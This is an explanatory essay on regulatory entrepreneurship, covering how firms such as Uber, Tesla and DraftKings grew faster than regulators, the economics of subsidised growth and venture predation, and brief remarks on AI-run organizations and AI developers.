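# Regulatory entrepreneurship and growing faster than the law

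## What is regulatory entrepreneurship?

Regulatory entrepreneurship means pursuing a line of business where changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. The best-known case is Uber, whose phone app connects passengers with nearby drivers. When Uber started, most American cities regulated taxis heavily, often requiring a scarce license for each cab and setting fares by fixed formulas. The company could not grow far unless officials dropped, rewrote or stopped enforcing those rules. Airbnb, through which people rent out rooms and homes for short stays, similarly faced local limits on such rentals. The name comes from two American law professors, Pollman and Barry (2017), whose paper *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* called such companies "agents of legal change".

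An earlier draft of the article (Barry and Pollman, 2016) clarifies that the term applies to a line of business, and that a company may have several. Google's search engine was already legal and very profitable when Google began to develop self-driving cars, which could not succeed commercially unless states allowed them on their roads. Google was therefore a regulatory entrepreneur in its car business but not in search.

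The change in the law need not be formal either. If a regulator credibly commits to not enforcing a rule, the firm benefits as much as it would from an amended statute, although a later official may take a different view. Regulatory entrepreneurship is also a matter of degree. Every business would like more favorable rules, and Barry and Pollman set no threshold for how important legal change must be to count. The clear cases are businesses that would close, or stay very small, if the law remained as it was and officials enforced it.

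### Lobbying, arbitrage and evasion

Companies have taken part in American politics since at least the 1800s, and by a count that Barry and Pollman cite, corporations reported spending $1.84 billion on lobbying in 2012. Most corporate lobbying defends a business that is already legal. Carmakers, for example, fought stricter fuel-efficiency rules for decades, but they were not founded on a plan to legalize carmaking. American banks came closer to regulatory entrepreneurship. The law once confined them to particular areas, and they pushed for years against those limits, which gradually gave way. But a bank could make money within the limits, and its founders had not counted on changing them. Conventional lobbyists also seek quiet access to officials, whereas regulatory entrepreneurs often do best by making a dispute as public as they can.

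Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs to benefit from existing law without trying to change it. A typical arbitrageur changes the form of a deal but keeps its economic substance, so that a lighter rule applies. Omari Simmons, who reviewed the published article for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, accepted the distinction between arbitrage and regulatory entrepreneurship but warned that it may blur in practice.

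In *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet*, a reply to Pollman and Barry, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2017) describes regulatory entrepreneurs as the second generation of firms that looked for profit at the edges of the legal system. The first generation, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, relied on what he calls evasion, meaning concealment or a convenient location. The second moved to avoidance, which means keeping the law from applying directly. The most successful of these firms used "mimicry", shaping conduct that might be illegal or regulated to resemble conduct that was neither.

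Mimicry resembles arbitrage, since both change the form of an activity to escape a rule. The difference between an arbitrageur and a regulatory entrepreneur must therefore lie in their plans. An arbitrageur is content for the gap in the law to stay open, preferably unnoticed, while a regulatory entrepreneur uses the gap to get established and expects lawmakers or enforcers to confirm the position later. Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, distinguished mechanisms for avoiding law from mechanisms for changing it, and regulatory entrepreneurs use the first to gain time for the second.

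Wu's distinction between avoidance and concealment holds up better. Regulatory entrepreneurs sometimes break the law, and Barry and Pollman observe that whether a firm's reading of the law is correct is "not a first-order concern" when it enters a market. But they operate openly because they want customers to complain and sign petitions if officials take the service away. Operating openly does not necessarily make the conduct defensible, and Wu thinks some avoidance is morally little different from securities fraud or tax evasion.

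Barry and Pollman describe four tactics, which firms usually combine:

- Gray areas: the firm starts trading where the law is unclear or unfavorable, on an aggressive reading of the rules, and does not ask permission first.
- Growth: it adds users fast, often at a loss, so that by the time regulators act it is "too big to ban".
- User mobilization: it uses its app, mailing lists and data to get customers and workers to press officials on its behalf.
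- Conventional lobbying: it hires lobbyists and former officials, and puts people with political connections on its board.

How well they work depends on the kind of business, the penalties and the level of government involved.

### Tesla and the dealer laws

Many American states forbid carmakers to sell new cars directly to the public and require them to sell through independent dealers. States passed these laws to protect the dealers, and they also make it hard for a manufacturer to end a dealership, even over poor service. The laws had been in force for more than fifty years when Barry and Pollman wrote, and the big car companies had tried several times to scale them back.

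Tesla's founders started the company in 2003 to make electric cars, and they concluded that dealers would sell them badly. Electric cars took longer to sell, required sales staff to learn about them, and brought in less of the repair work that dealerships depend on. Tesla therefore planned from the beginning to sell directly to customers, which was illegal in many states. When it offered shares to the public, it told investors in its registration statement that it would have to persuade "customers, suppliers and regulators" that its business model was valid. Tesla is an unusually clear example of regulatory entrepreneurship because the company itself disclosed its need for legal change as a risk.

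Tesla could argue that older laws against direct sales did not cover it. Legislators had meant those laws to stop carmakers from competing with their own franchised dealers, and Tesla had never had any, as Electrek's *Tesla launches new multi-state effort against direct-sales ban* points out. The argument was strongest where the statute was vague. Massachusetts' highest court ruled for Tesla in 2014, and the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a decision against it in May 2023 (Loveday 2023, *State Supreme Court Reverses Ban On Tesla Store Sales*). The argument was much weaker in a state like Wisconsin, where the ban on direct sales is explicit and nearly 35 years old (Pulley 2025).

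Tesla started with far less influence in state legislatures than car dealers had. In the 2011–2012 election cycle, dealers and their employees gave more than $15 million to state and local candidates, while Tesla gave $500. The company then hired well-connected lobbyists, spending over half a million dollars a year on them in Texas alone, but Texas kept its ban. Tesla's customers were also unlikely to be an effective political force, since its cheapest car cost about $70,000 for years and wealthy buyers with plenty of other cars to choose from attract little sympathy.

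In some states, Tesla won only a narrow exemption. New Jersey's 2015 law let a manufacturer open up to four dealerships of its own if it made zero-emission vehicles and had held a New Jersey license before 2014. Washington had already passed an exemption with no cap on the number of stores, but only for companies with a state license from before 2014. Tesla had such a license in both states, but a firm that arrived later could never obtain one, however similar its cars. Barry and Pollman mention Elio Motors, which planned to sell a very cheap, fuel-efficient car and would not have qualified. Elio itself sought bills too narrow to cover Tesla. Such exemptions suit the two parties with the most influence over them, because the company gets its stores and the dealers keep the ban for everyone else.

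Washington has since allowed some more manufacturers to sell directly to customers. Its new statute, SB 6354, covers manufacturers that make only electric vehicles, are incorporated in the United States and have never signed a franchise agreement with a dealer. They must also have had a service facility in the state by January 1, 2026, and 300 of their vehicles registered there before 2026. *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley Austin, traces the bill to private negotiations between manufacturers and dealers, who had a reason to settle because a statewide ballot initiative might have gone further. Most future entrants still can't sell directly, because the new law, like the old one, relies on cutoff dates.

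State laws on direct sales still vary, and counts from different years measure slightly different things. In December 2015, Pew Charitable Trusts (2015) listed five states with a ban (Connecticut, Michigan, Texas, Utah and West Virginia) and about 20 where Tesla had been able to open stores. For 2020–2021, the National Conference of State Legislatures, cited by Pulley, counted 17 states that barred direct sales and 18 that allowed them, with the rest in between. Sidley reports that more than 20 states let electric vehicle makers sell directly, while others allow one company or a small group to do so. Not every change has favored Tesla. Arkansas amended its law in 2021 to prohibit direct leasing as well, according to the encyclopedia article *Tesla US dealership disputes*.

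Tesla worked around laws it could not change. In 2021 it opened a store on Nambé Pueblo land in New Mexico, where, Fortune (2021) reported, state law does not apply, and it made a similar arrangement with the Mohegan Tribe in Connecticut. In Wisconsin it runs galleries whose staff may show a car but may not discuss its price; Kansas and West Virginia forbid even those, according to SlashGear's *Why Tesla Can't Open Dealerships In Wisconsin*. Teslarati lists two other workarounds: leasing cars instead of selling them, and recording a purchase as an out-of-state transaction. All of this is arbitrage in the strict sense, but Tesla did it while lobbying for new statutes and, in Louisiana, suing over the old one, so Simmons's warning about blurry distinctions applies to the company.

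An exemption that benefits a single firm is also easy for lawmakers to target. In 2025, New York lawmakers who had fallen out with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, proposed taking away the company's exemption and giving it to rivals such as Rivian and Lucid. One of them told Fortune (2025) that she was "making amends" for having been wrong about him.

Federal Express is an older case that Barry and Pollman place on the border of their definition. The company was founded in 1971 and did not set out to change any law. It first tried to work within the federal rules on air cargo, but could not make the business viable that way, and in 1976 it began to lobby hard for deregulation. Congress deregulated air cargo the next year. That was very fast for a federal statute, and it took luck. The largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, switched sides, and Alfred Kahn, who chaired the agency that oversaw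 the industry, was an ally. The act also gave existing carriers a year to enter new markets without competition, so the preference for existing firms dates back at least to the 1970s.

### Some legal terms

How a firm tries to change a rule depends on which government makes it. In the United States, cities usually regulate taxis and the use of buildings. States license car dealers and drivers, and they also decide how much power their cities have. Copyright, securities and vehicle safety standards are mainly federal. Preemption occurs when a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate a matter. A company that has lost in ten cities may be able to reverse all ten defeats with one state law. The European Union adds another level of law above that of its member countries. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each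 member state must achieve through its own law. EU law overrides conflicting national rules, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what EU law means.

A cease-and-desist order is a demand from an agency or a prosecutor that a firm stop doing something. Its legal force varies, and many firms keep operating while they dispute it. Uber reportedly ignored one in San Francisco, its first city. In November 2015, New York's attorney general sent such orders to DraftKings and FanDuel, which run online fantasy-sports contests for money. Both companies kept operating and asked the courts to block him. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys one is in contempt of court and risks fines or sometimes jail. Napster, an early music-sharing service, declared bankruptcy after it gave up trying to comply with an injunction.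 A firm's response time is the time from its launch to the first decision it is legally required to obey. An injunction ends that period unless a higher court suspends it, but a warning letter normally does not.

Some rules require approval before launch. A new medicine needs a license before anyone may sell it, and in many cities a taxi needs one before it may carry passengers. Other rules let a firm start when it likes but make it liable if it causes harm. A company that launches without a license it arguably needs turns the first kind of rule into something like the second. Officials then have to find the breach, prove it and withdraw a service that people already use, rather than decide beforehand whether to allow it.

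### Why the question of AI arises

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, with people as owners, signatories or occasional supervisors. Such organizations are relevant here because of the role speed plays in regulatory entrepreneurship. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, explained that role in a comment on Airbnb that Barry and Pollman quote. He argued that established businesses need time to react, and governments need time to debate, draft, amend, pass and enforce a rule. Airbnb, "moving at internet speed", would probably be viable worldwide before they had finished. In The Regulatory Review's interview *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman called this a "timing problem" for regulators.

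If a firm's advantage comes from moving faster than the government, anything that speeds up only the firm should increase that advantage. AI systems might do this by reading local rules, preparing filings or planning entry into many cities at once, while public hearings still take place on their scheduled dates. But a ride-hailing firm also needs drivers and cars, which faster decisions can't supply, and officials can use AI systems too. Barry and Pollman expected advances in computing to make regulatory entrepreneurship more common because companies would know more about their users and reach them more easily, but they had in mind companies with human managers. Wong also assumed that most of the public would favor the company by the time the rules arrived. A faster firm would face the rules sooner, perhaps before it had won the public over.

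## How does rapid growth protect a firm from the law?

Growth protects a firm mainly by making it politically riskier for officials to enforce a rule against it, though the firm's legal position may be no stronger than before. Hardly anyone notices when an agency closes a service with 200 customers, but if it closes one that 200,000 people use to get to work or to pay their rent, the officials responsible can expect complaints, bad press and perhaps lost votes.

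### The usual sequence

Collier, Dubal and Carter's *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* divides Uber's American history into two steps. The company first disregarded taxi rules that no government had repealed, and the political fight over new rules came afterwards.

The firm first launches, relying on a favorable reading of the law. Even if a statute's literal wording covers the new business, the firm can argue that legislators could not have had in mind a business that did not yet exist. Some firms launch even after officials have told them not to. In 2014 the New York attorney general's office complained in court that Lyft, Uber's main competitor, had "simply waltzed into New York" despite warnings from three agencies.

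The firm then adds users as fast as it can, often with investors' money. Uber at one point cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and paid its drivers the difference.

When ordered to stop, the firm keeps operating and either disputes the order or treats the penalties as a business expense, as Uber did in Paris when it paid its drivers' fines. Mazur and Serafin (2022) argue in *Stalling the State*, a study of Uber in Poland, that the company moved fast and also slowed the government down. They describe five ways of doing so: reinventing legal classifications, dragging out court proceedings, using up front-line officials' time, delaying new regulations, and complying late or not at all. Delay can suit officials too. By tolerating Uber, they could offer voters cheaper rides and new jobs without passing a deregulation law that the taxi industry would have fought. Delay also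 gives the firm time to gain a constituency, which it lacks at the start. A constituency is a group of people who would lose something if officials restricted the firm and who are willing to act politically to prevent that.

The remaining steps are to mobilize users, bargain, and obtain either a new statute or tolerated status. Uber went through them very quickly in Virginia. In 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to cease all operations in the state. Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, who normally had little to do with the public. Within a few days hundreds of customers had sent angry emails, and the official worked through the weekend to answer them. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. The lobbyists then proposed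 a temporary operating permit, which the state granted to both Uber and Lyft several weeks later.

Barry and Pollman use Virginia as an example of user mobilization. But the emails and the lobbyists arrived together, so it is hard to know which persuaded the secretary. Uber also got what it needed before any legislator voted.

### How many users a delay is worth

The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real company. Suppose a firm launches in a city with 1,000 users and the number doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has

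users = 1,000 × 2^(t/d)

If a firm starts with 1,000 users and the number doubles every three months, it will double eight times in the 24 months before the first binding decision, reaching 256,000. Now suppose only about 500,000 people in the city would ever use the service.

| Doubling time | Users if the decision comes after 12 months | Users if it comes after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4,000 | 16,000 |
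| 3 months | 16,000 | 256,000 |
| 2 months | 64,000 | about 500,000 (market full after 18 months) |

Each additional year of delay gains the firm more users than the year before. A firm that starts with 1,000 users and doubles every three months adds 15,000 in the first year and 240,000 in the second. Until the market is full, the factor by which the firm grows before the regulator responds depends only on the ratio of the response time to the doubling time. If the firm doubles in half the time, a regulator that responds in half the time cancels the advantage.

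The market fills after about nine doublings, since 1,000 × 2⁹ is 512,000. A firm that doubles every two months fills it in 18 months and adds no one in the six months before the decision. If it doubled every month, it would fill the market in nine months, fifteen months before the decision. Growing faster wouldn't add more people in that city, but it would give them more time to form habits and come to depend on the income.

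Real growth also slows before a market is full, because the remaining customers are harder to find. On a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve with the same starting point, initial growth rate and ceiling, the firm in the middle row would have about 170,000 users after 24 months instead of 256,000. The number of users is only a rough measure of political strength, since in Virginia a few hundred emails, with help from lobbyists, were enough.

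### Which businesses and laws suit the strategy

Barry and Pollman list conditions that favor regulatory entrepreneurs and give a reason for each. They derived the conditions from well-known cases, and nobody has tested them on a large sample of firms. *Platforms´ regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe* similarly says that the wider literature often mentions how platforms disrupt regulation but has rarely studied it systematically.

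The firm needs enough users to fight back before regulators act, so its product should be scalable, meaning that the firm can add users quickly and easily. A software company can grow this way because serving one more user costs almost nothing, but an advertising agency cannot because it does new work for each client.

The firm also needs frequent contact with its users, since each contact is a chance to send them a political message. Knowing where they live helps, because legislators pay more attention to people who can vote for them. Having users with a lot at stake, such as drivers who earn hundreds of dollars a week through the app, helps even more. When the Illinois legislature passed a restrictive bill, Uber put a message in its app asking riders to sign a petition for a veto, and 25,000 people signed in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill, but Uber then needed conventional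 lobbying to defeat an attempt to override him.

A firm is better protected when it has many users and some of them are well off. Barry and Pollman cite research by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy is hard to change and changes most readily when people with high incomes want it to. A firm also benefits from having users of modest means, who make better advertisements because their stories attract more sympathy.

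The type of penalty determines who bears the risk. If the law only fines the company, managers can compare the fine with the value of growth, and if the fine is low enough, the company may not even need to change the law. The investor Yishan Wong wrote that if the violation is fairly minor, founders personally risk little beyond the time they put into a company that others may sue out of existence. Founders risk more when the penalty includes prison. In some states, running a money-transfer business without a license is a felony, which has made companies that offer payments by phone more cautious.

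State and local rules are easier targets than national ones. They usually change faster, which matters to a startup that has money for only a limited time, and fights over them cost less. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had spent about $30 million in total, while the 2012 federal elections cost about $7 billion. A company can also start in the friendliest places and survive some defeats, which it cannot do when it faces a single national rule. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company began service across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several suburbs. Portland's mayor said Uber had "surrounded us". Jotwell's review of the article adds that the targeted rule should ideally also be unpopular.

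A growing firm is better off fighting before legislators and elected executives than in court, because elected officials depend on votes. A federal judge, appointed for life, has little reason to fear a petition. Napster gained users from the publicity when record companies sued it, but those users didn't help it in court. A lawsuit can still be useful if it lasts long enough for the firm to grow and lobby before the judges rule.

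The fantasy-sports dispute in New York shows how much the results of rapid growth can vary. DraftKings and FanDuel had each spent more than $100 million on television advertising and were signing up tens of thousands of users a day before the attorney general called their business illegal gambling and ordered them to stop in November 2015. Both cited their popularity in response, and DraftKings claimed more than half a million customers in the state. A trial judge still barred them from taking New Yorkers' bets in December, though an appeals court suspended his order the same day. In March 2016 the companies agreed to stop taking paid entries in New York while they waited for the legislature. Legislators passed a bill to legalize and regulate the contests in June, and the governor signed it in August. The companies were out of the New York market by then, so their protection came from past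 customers who wanted the games back, together with lobbying.

### Uber in New York, 2015 and 2018

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap that would have slowed Uber's expansion in the city, the country's largest taxi market. Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app, which it claimed showed passengers what service would be like under his plan. The feature consistently predicted a 25-minute wait and then directed passengers to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to people who would attend a protest there.

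Uber's television advertisements dealt with jobs more than waiting times. Drivers described struggling to find work or pay their mortgages before they joined Uber. The company said it would create 10,000 jobs in the city over the next year, and it accused the mayor, who had received large donations from the taxi industry, of putting his donors first. This allowed a company worth tens of billions of dollars to present itself as defending working people against rich owners of taxi licenses.

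The administration dropped the cap. According to The Nation's *Uber Wins a Battle With New York, Now It's War*, the city council had reportedly shelved the plan for at least four months. Uber gained three years before the council voted, in August 2018, to stop licensing new ride-hailing vehicles for a year, except for cars that could carry wheelchairs.

Uber had far more passengers in New York in 2018, when it lost its fight against a cap, than in 2015, so the size of its user base cannot explain the loss. Seidl (2022) studied the New York disputes in *The politics of platform capitalism* and concluded that regulation succeeds or fails depending on who can assemble a broad coalition, and that the stories people tell about an issue affect who joins. In 2015 drivers were the public face of Uber's campaign. By 2018 Uber's rapid growth had led many drivers to support a cap, because every new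 car on the street left fewer fares for the rest.

Uber's growth had limited what New York City could do by 2018. The cap that year applied to new licenses and left existing cars on the road, and by then hardly anyone was proposing to remove Uber altogether. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) uses the term "contentious compliance" for how the company adapted to local rules in New York, Madrid and Berlin while continuing to challenge them. On this view, most disputes end somewhere between a ban and complete freedom to operate, and a firm with many users can expect better terms.

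### When users are useful allies

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2020) offer an explanation for why users help some firms and not others. Older theories of business influence emphasized lobbying and the threat to move jobs or investment elsewhere. Large platforms have another advantage, which they call "platform power". Politicians expect voters to be angry if a rule takes away a service they use every day, so they often leave the firm alone without waiting for complaints. People also depend on their electricity company, but they don't love it and want the government to keep its prices down. They may love Lego but can do without it, whereas they both love and depend on platforms such as Uber and Amazon.

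The alliance between a company and its users can break when an issue sets their interests against each other. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through large internet companies, and the public anger helped to strengthen a European privacy law that had attracted little attention. The alliance can also break when an issue leads people to think as citizens instead of as consumers. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions turned the argument about Uber into one about tax evasion by its drivers. The largest union paid for comic videos about Poul Uberman, a man who is enthusiastic about Uber but has relatives and colleagues who rely on the welfare state. The videos received over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

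Users also need to be able to vote for the politicians the firm wants to influence. Uber's passengers mostly live in the city where they ride. Most of Airbnb's guests live somewhere else, and city governments have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber as a result, according to Culpepper and Thelen.

Appointed regulators are harder to sway than elected officials. In 2015 Facebook wanted to offer Indians Free Basics, which gave free access to selected internet services. Critics said it would violate the principle that network operators should treat all content equally. Facebook spent $45 million on publicity and urged its users to write to the telecommunications regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against it in February 2016.

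One could easily use this theory to explain any result after the fact, by saying that people thought as consumers whenever the company won and as citizens whenever it lost. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that platform power is too recent for systematic tests and present their cases as illustrations. The conditions about voters and regulators are more useful for prediction, since one can check them before a dispute begins.

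TikTok's large American user base did not stop the U.S. House from passing a bill in March 2024 to force the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or see it banned. TikTok claimed about 170 million American users, many of whom opened it every day. On March 7, it showed many of them a message urging them to call their representatives about the bill, and the calls overwhelmed some congressional offices. The committee considering the bill approved it that day, 50 to 0, and the House passed it the following week, 352 to 65. Several members said the calls had confirmed their worry that a company under Chinese influence could direct Americans politically.

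TikTok's campaign used much the same method as Uber's in New York, on a far larger scale. But TikTok was fighting a federal bill, so it could not turn to a friendlier city or state. Its opponents had also made national security the issue, which meant that an effective campaign strengthened the case for the bill. The bill became law in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump, who had said the app helped him with young voters, took office that month and postponed enforcement several times. TikTok remained available, and ByteDance gave up majority control of its American business in January 2026.

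## Who pays for growing faster than regulators?

Investors pay for most of this growth at first. Uber charged less for rides than they cost, and the difference came largely from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies with money from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. If such a company fails, its shareholders usually bear the loss, because startups raise most of their money by selling shares, as Pollman explained to The Regulatory Review.

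### Blitzscaling

Blitzscaling is the usual Silicon Valley term for this kind of growth. Hoffman and Yeh (2018), in *Blitzscaling*, define it as putting speed ahead of efficiency even when the outcome is uncertain. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had invested in Airbnb, so he stood to profit from the strategy he recommended. He and Yeh think a startup is ready to blitzscale once it has an excellent product, a clear and sizable market, and a reliable way to reach customers.

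Their opening example is Airbnb's race against Wimdu, a German copy of its website. Within weeks of its founding in 2011, Wimdu had 400 employees and 20 offices, while Airbnb had 40 employees and one office. Wimdu's backers offered to sell it in exchange for a quarter of Airbnb. Airbnb refused, raised $112 million and opened nine offices abroad by the spring of 2012. By then, its bookings had grown tenfold in a little over a year.

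Airbnb grew quickly to beat a rival, but that growth also put it ahead of city governments. None of the three conditions concerns the law, so a company can meet them all while its main product is illegal in its largest markets. The book has a part on responsible blitzscaling. Greylock's podcast page about the book, *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup*, adds that speed does not excuse founders from considering unintended consequences, though a founder could accept that duty and still launch without a license.

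### What a cheap ride buys

In a hypothetical ride, a passenger pays $10. The firm passes $7.50 of the fare to the driver and adds a $3.50 bonus, so the driver receives $11. Insurance, card fees and customer support cost another $2. The ride costs $13, and investors pay the $3 that the fare doesn't cover. To break even without cutting the driver's pay, the firm would have to raise the fare by 30 percent.

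Uber (2019) told investors that in some markets a driver's share of the fare plus bonuses had at times exceeded the full price of the trip. It disclosed this in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

The $3 attracts customers and gives both passengers and drivers a reason to defend the firm, since passengers would pay more and drivers would earn less if officials stopped the service. A subsidy can therefore win both market share and political supporters. Sometimes firms offered benefits explicitly in exchange for support. At the 2015 protest outside New York's City Hall, Uber rewarded supporters with free rides and offered T-shirts and sandwiches to passersby who joined in, according to Barry and Pollman.

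This kind of support may depend on a subsidy that cannot last. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) describes a taxi driver who sees how much Uber pays, does not realize that investors are subsidizing it, and buys a car to drive for the company. When the subsidy ends, the driver can no longer afford the car. Until then, the driver has a strong reason to oppose a ban on Uber.

### Uber's losses

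Uber raised around $24 billion from private investors before it listed on the stock market in May 2019. Its operating losses, which leave out gains from selling parts of the business, were $644 million in 2014 and $1.3 billion in 2015. The next three years were much worse:

| Year | Revenue | Operating loss | Payments to drivers above what Uber earned from them | Legal, tax and regulatory charges |
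|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $3.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $507 million | $49 million |
| 2017 | $7.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $530 million | $440 million |
| 2018 | $11.3 billion | $3.0 billion | $837 million | $340 million |

Uber's operating losses for the five years add up to about $12 billion. In its prospectus, Uber reported a smaller accumulated deficit of $7.9 billion because that figure also counts other gains. It made a net profit of $997 million in 2018 because it had $5.0 billion of other income, including gains from selling its Russian and Southeast Asian businesses. Uber reported its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2023 and its first annual operating profit for the same year.

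Uber spent only part of the $12 billion on attracting passengers and drivers. It also spent on research, including a self-driving car project that cost more than $2.5 billion before the company gave it up. Its legal, tax and regulatory charges, which cover disputes of every kind, came to $829 million over the three years, about 8 percent of the operating losses.

### The venture predation argument

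Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out competitors and then raising prices to recover the losses. From the late 1950s, economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that it rarely makes sense, because the predator sells more than its rivals and so loses more, and the rivals can come back once prices rise. The U.S. Supreme Court largely accepted this view. Since 1993, plaintiffs have had to show that the predator had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses, and hardly any have done so.

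Wansley and Weinstein argue that early venture investors can profit from a startup that sells below cost, even if it never manages to charge high prices later. The investors give the startup a large amount of cash, and it sells below cost until it dominates its market. The investors, and often the founders, then sell their shares to people who believe that the company will be able to charge high prices.

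The way venture funds work makes it attractive to gamble on growing faster than regulators. A fund typically lasts ten years, so each company has about five or six years to grow before the fund has to sell its stake. Most investments fail or do modestly, and one or two must pay for the rest. Because the managers keep about a fifth of the profits, they care more about the chance of an enormous success than about the risk of losing one investment, whether to an unfavorable court ruling or to anything else. Private companies also disclose little about their costs, so competitors and their lenders may mistake a subsidized price for a sign of a more efficient business.

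Benchmark, a venture capital firm, invested $9 million in Uber in 2011 and eventually made about $5.8 billion from the company. Early investors can profit even when later ones lose money, as happened at WeWork, which rented out shared office space. WeWork opened offices near its competitors' and undercut them, and its private valuation reached $47 billion before its attempt to go public failed in 2019. By then, Benchmark had reportedly sold shares for $315.5 million, about 15 times what it had invested. The Japanese investor SoftBank invested or lent more than $20 billion and lost most of it.

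Uber's share sale was less straightforward. Benchmark still owned 11 percent when the company listed, according to Fortune (2019), and Uber itself was selling nearly all the shares on offer. Buyers could also read in the prospectus that the company might never make a profit, so the risk was known. Only three months after the listing, Abril (2019) reported in *Uber's Stock Plunges 6% on Growing Losses* that second-quarter losses had widened. Wansley and Weinstein's argument does not require anyone to deceive buyers, because genuine uncertainty about future profits may be enough to keep the share price high.

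### Investment or predation?

The main reply is that such subsidies are a normal investment in a two-sided market. In ride-hailing, neither passengers nor drivers want to join until the other group has. A firm can solve this by paying both to join, and the service becomes more valuable to everyone once passengers can get a car quickly and drivers spend less time waiting. Uber gave a version of this explanation in its prospectus, saying it had cut fares and paid bonuses to build its network and remain competitive.

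Wansley and Weinstein accept that a new platform may need subsidies, but they object that Uber continued them long after it had enough passengers and drivers. Fortune (2023) quoted Weinstein as saying that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better." But continued subsidies are not decisive evidence of predation. Uber told investors that rivals were discounting heavily and that it felt compelled to match them. Passengers and drivers could switch to Lyft in seconds, so a firm that stopped discounting first might have lost both.

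Price rises after the discounts ended also do not by themselves show whether the subsidies were predatory or an investment. Wansley and Weinstein cite an estimate that the average price of a ride-hailing trip in the United States rose 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021, but a shortage of drivers contributed. A firm that had been selling below cost would have to raise its prices in either case. If the subsidies were predatory, prices should rise well above cost, and most steeply in cities where rivals have left. If they were an investment, the cost of each ride should fall as the network gets busier, and fares should stay close to that cost where competitors remain.

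The best evidence would therefore be figures for individual cities on fares, driver pay, waiting times and costs, before and after a competitor left. Board papers would also help if they showed whether managers planned to stop the subsidies at a certain number of drivers or when a rival gave up. Uber's operating profit in 2023 does not settle the question, since it could have come from higher prices or greater efficiency.

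Market shares only partly support the predation account. In New York, ride-hailing apps' share of all taxi and app rides rose from 12 percent in January 2015 to 76 percent in February 2020. Most cities fixed taxi fares, so taxis could not have matched the apps' discounts even with the money to do so. But Lyft survived, and Uber's share of the national ride-hailing market fell from over 90 percent in early 2015 to about 75 percent in May 2023, with Lyft holding the rest.

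Legal victories can also help competitors. Uber warned investors that future rivals might benefit from its regulatory approvals and court wins without having paid for them. If anyone can enter the market once the law has changed, the firm that paid for the change will struggle to earn its money back. Tesla's early exemptions avoided this problem in some states because their cutoff dates kept later companies out.

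### Capital as a clock

A firm that loses money has to get the law changed, or at least get a credible promise that regulators will tolerate it, before its investors stop funding it. The number of months it has is roughly its cash divided by its monthly loss. Uber received about $8.0 billion from the shares it sold to the public in May 2019, which would have covered a little over two and a half years of operating losses at the 2018 rate.

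Legal delay costs more when a firm is growing quickly. Consider the earlier example of a firm that starts with 1,000 users and doubles every three months, and suppose each user takes one ride a week at the $3 loss above. The firm loses about $14 million over the first 24 months. If the legal decision then comes three months late, it loses another $14 million. The delay doubles the number of people who might defend the firm, but it also doubles the amount investors have spent.

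Delay tends to help a firm that can keep operating and raise more money, as Uber did for years. It hurts a firm that has to stop while it waits, because the firm must still pay rent and salaries after losing revenue. This happened to DraftKings and FanDuel in New York after they stopped taking paid entries in March 2016, although they still had income from other states. A regulator with little money might therefore do better by keeping a firm out of the market than by fining it. Even an unresolved lawsuit can help the regulator if it makes new investors nervous when the firm needs to raise money.

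A stock market listing can also end investors' patience with losses, since the company must then report them every quarter. The scooter company Bird told potential investors that Uber and Lyft would not subsidize scooter rides because they were preparing to list. But a listing can raise billions of dollars, and it lets early investors sell their shares even if the legal question is unresolved.

### AI developers

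OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers have also grown with investors' money, but this alone does not make them regulatory entrepreneurs. WeWork lost billions of dollars without needing any change in the law, since renting out desks was already legal. A better test is whether the spending would make sense under existing law. Uber's discounts would fail this test in a city that banned its service but pass in one that had already legalized it.

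Most spending on data centers and general-purpose AI models probably doesn't depend on changing the law. Selling help with writing or programming is legal in most countries, and a data center has other uses if one product becomes illegal. The legal risk is greater when a model depends on copyrighted material used without permission, or when a product does work that normally requires a license, such as driving or medical diagnosis.

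AI systems most resemble Uber's discounted rides when people use them free or below cost. Unlike ordinary software, an AI model needs costly computing power for every answer, so a free chatbot can lose money each time someone uses it. A chatbot has no drivers to recruit, which weakens the argument from two-sided markets. In his foreword to *Blitzscaling*, Bill Gates offers another reason to attract users early: their feedback gives a company an advantage over competitors that lack it.

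A cheap chatbot may also give its users a reason to oppose restrictions, as a cheap ride does, but spending on chips does not directly create such a group. A developer's total losses are therefore a poor measure of how much political support it is buying. Better measures would be how much it subsidizes each user and how much those users would miss the service.

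## Why did Uber do better in American states than in Europe?

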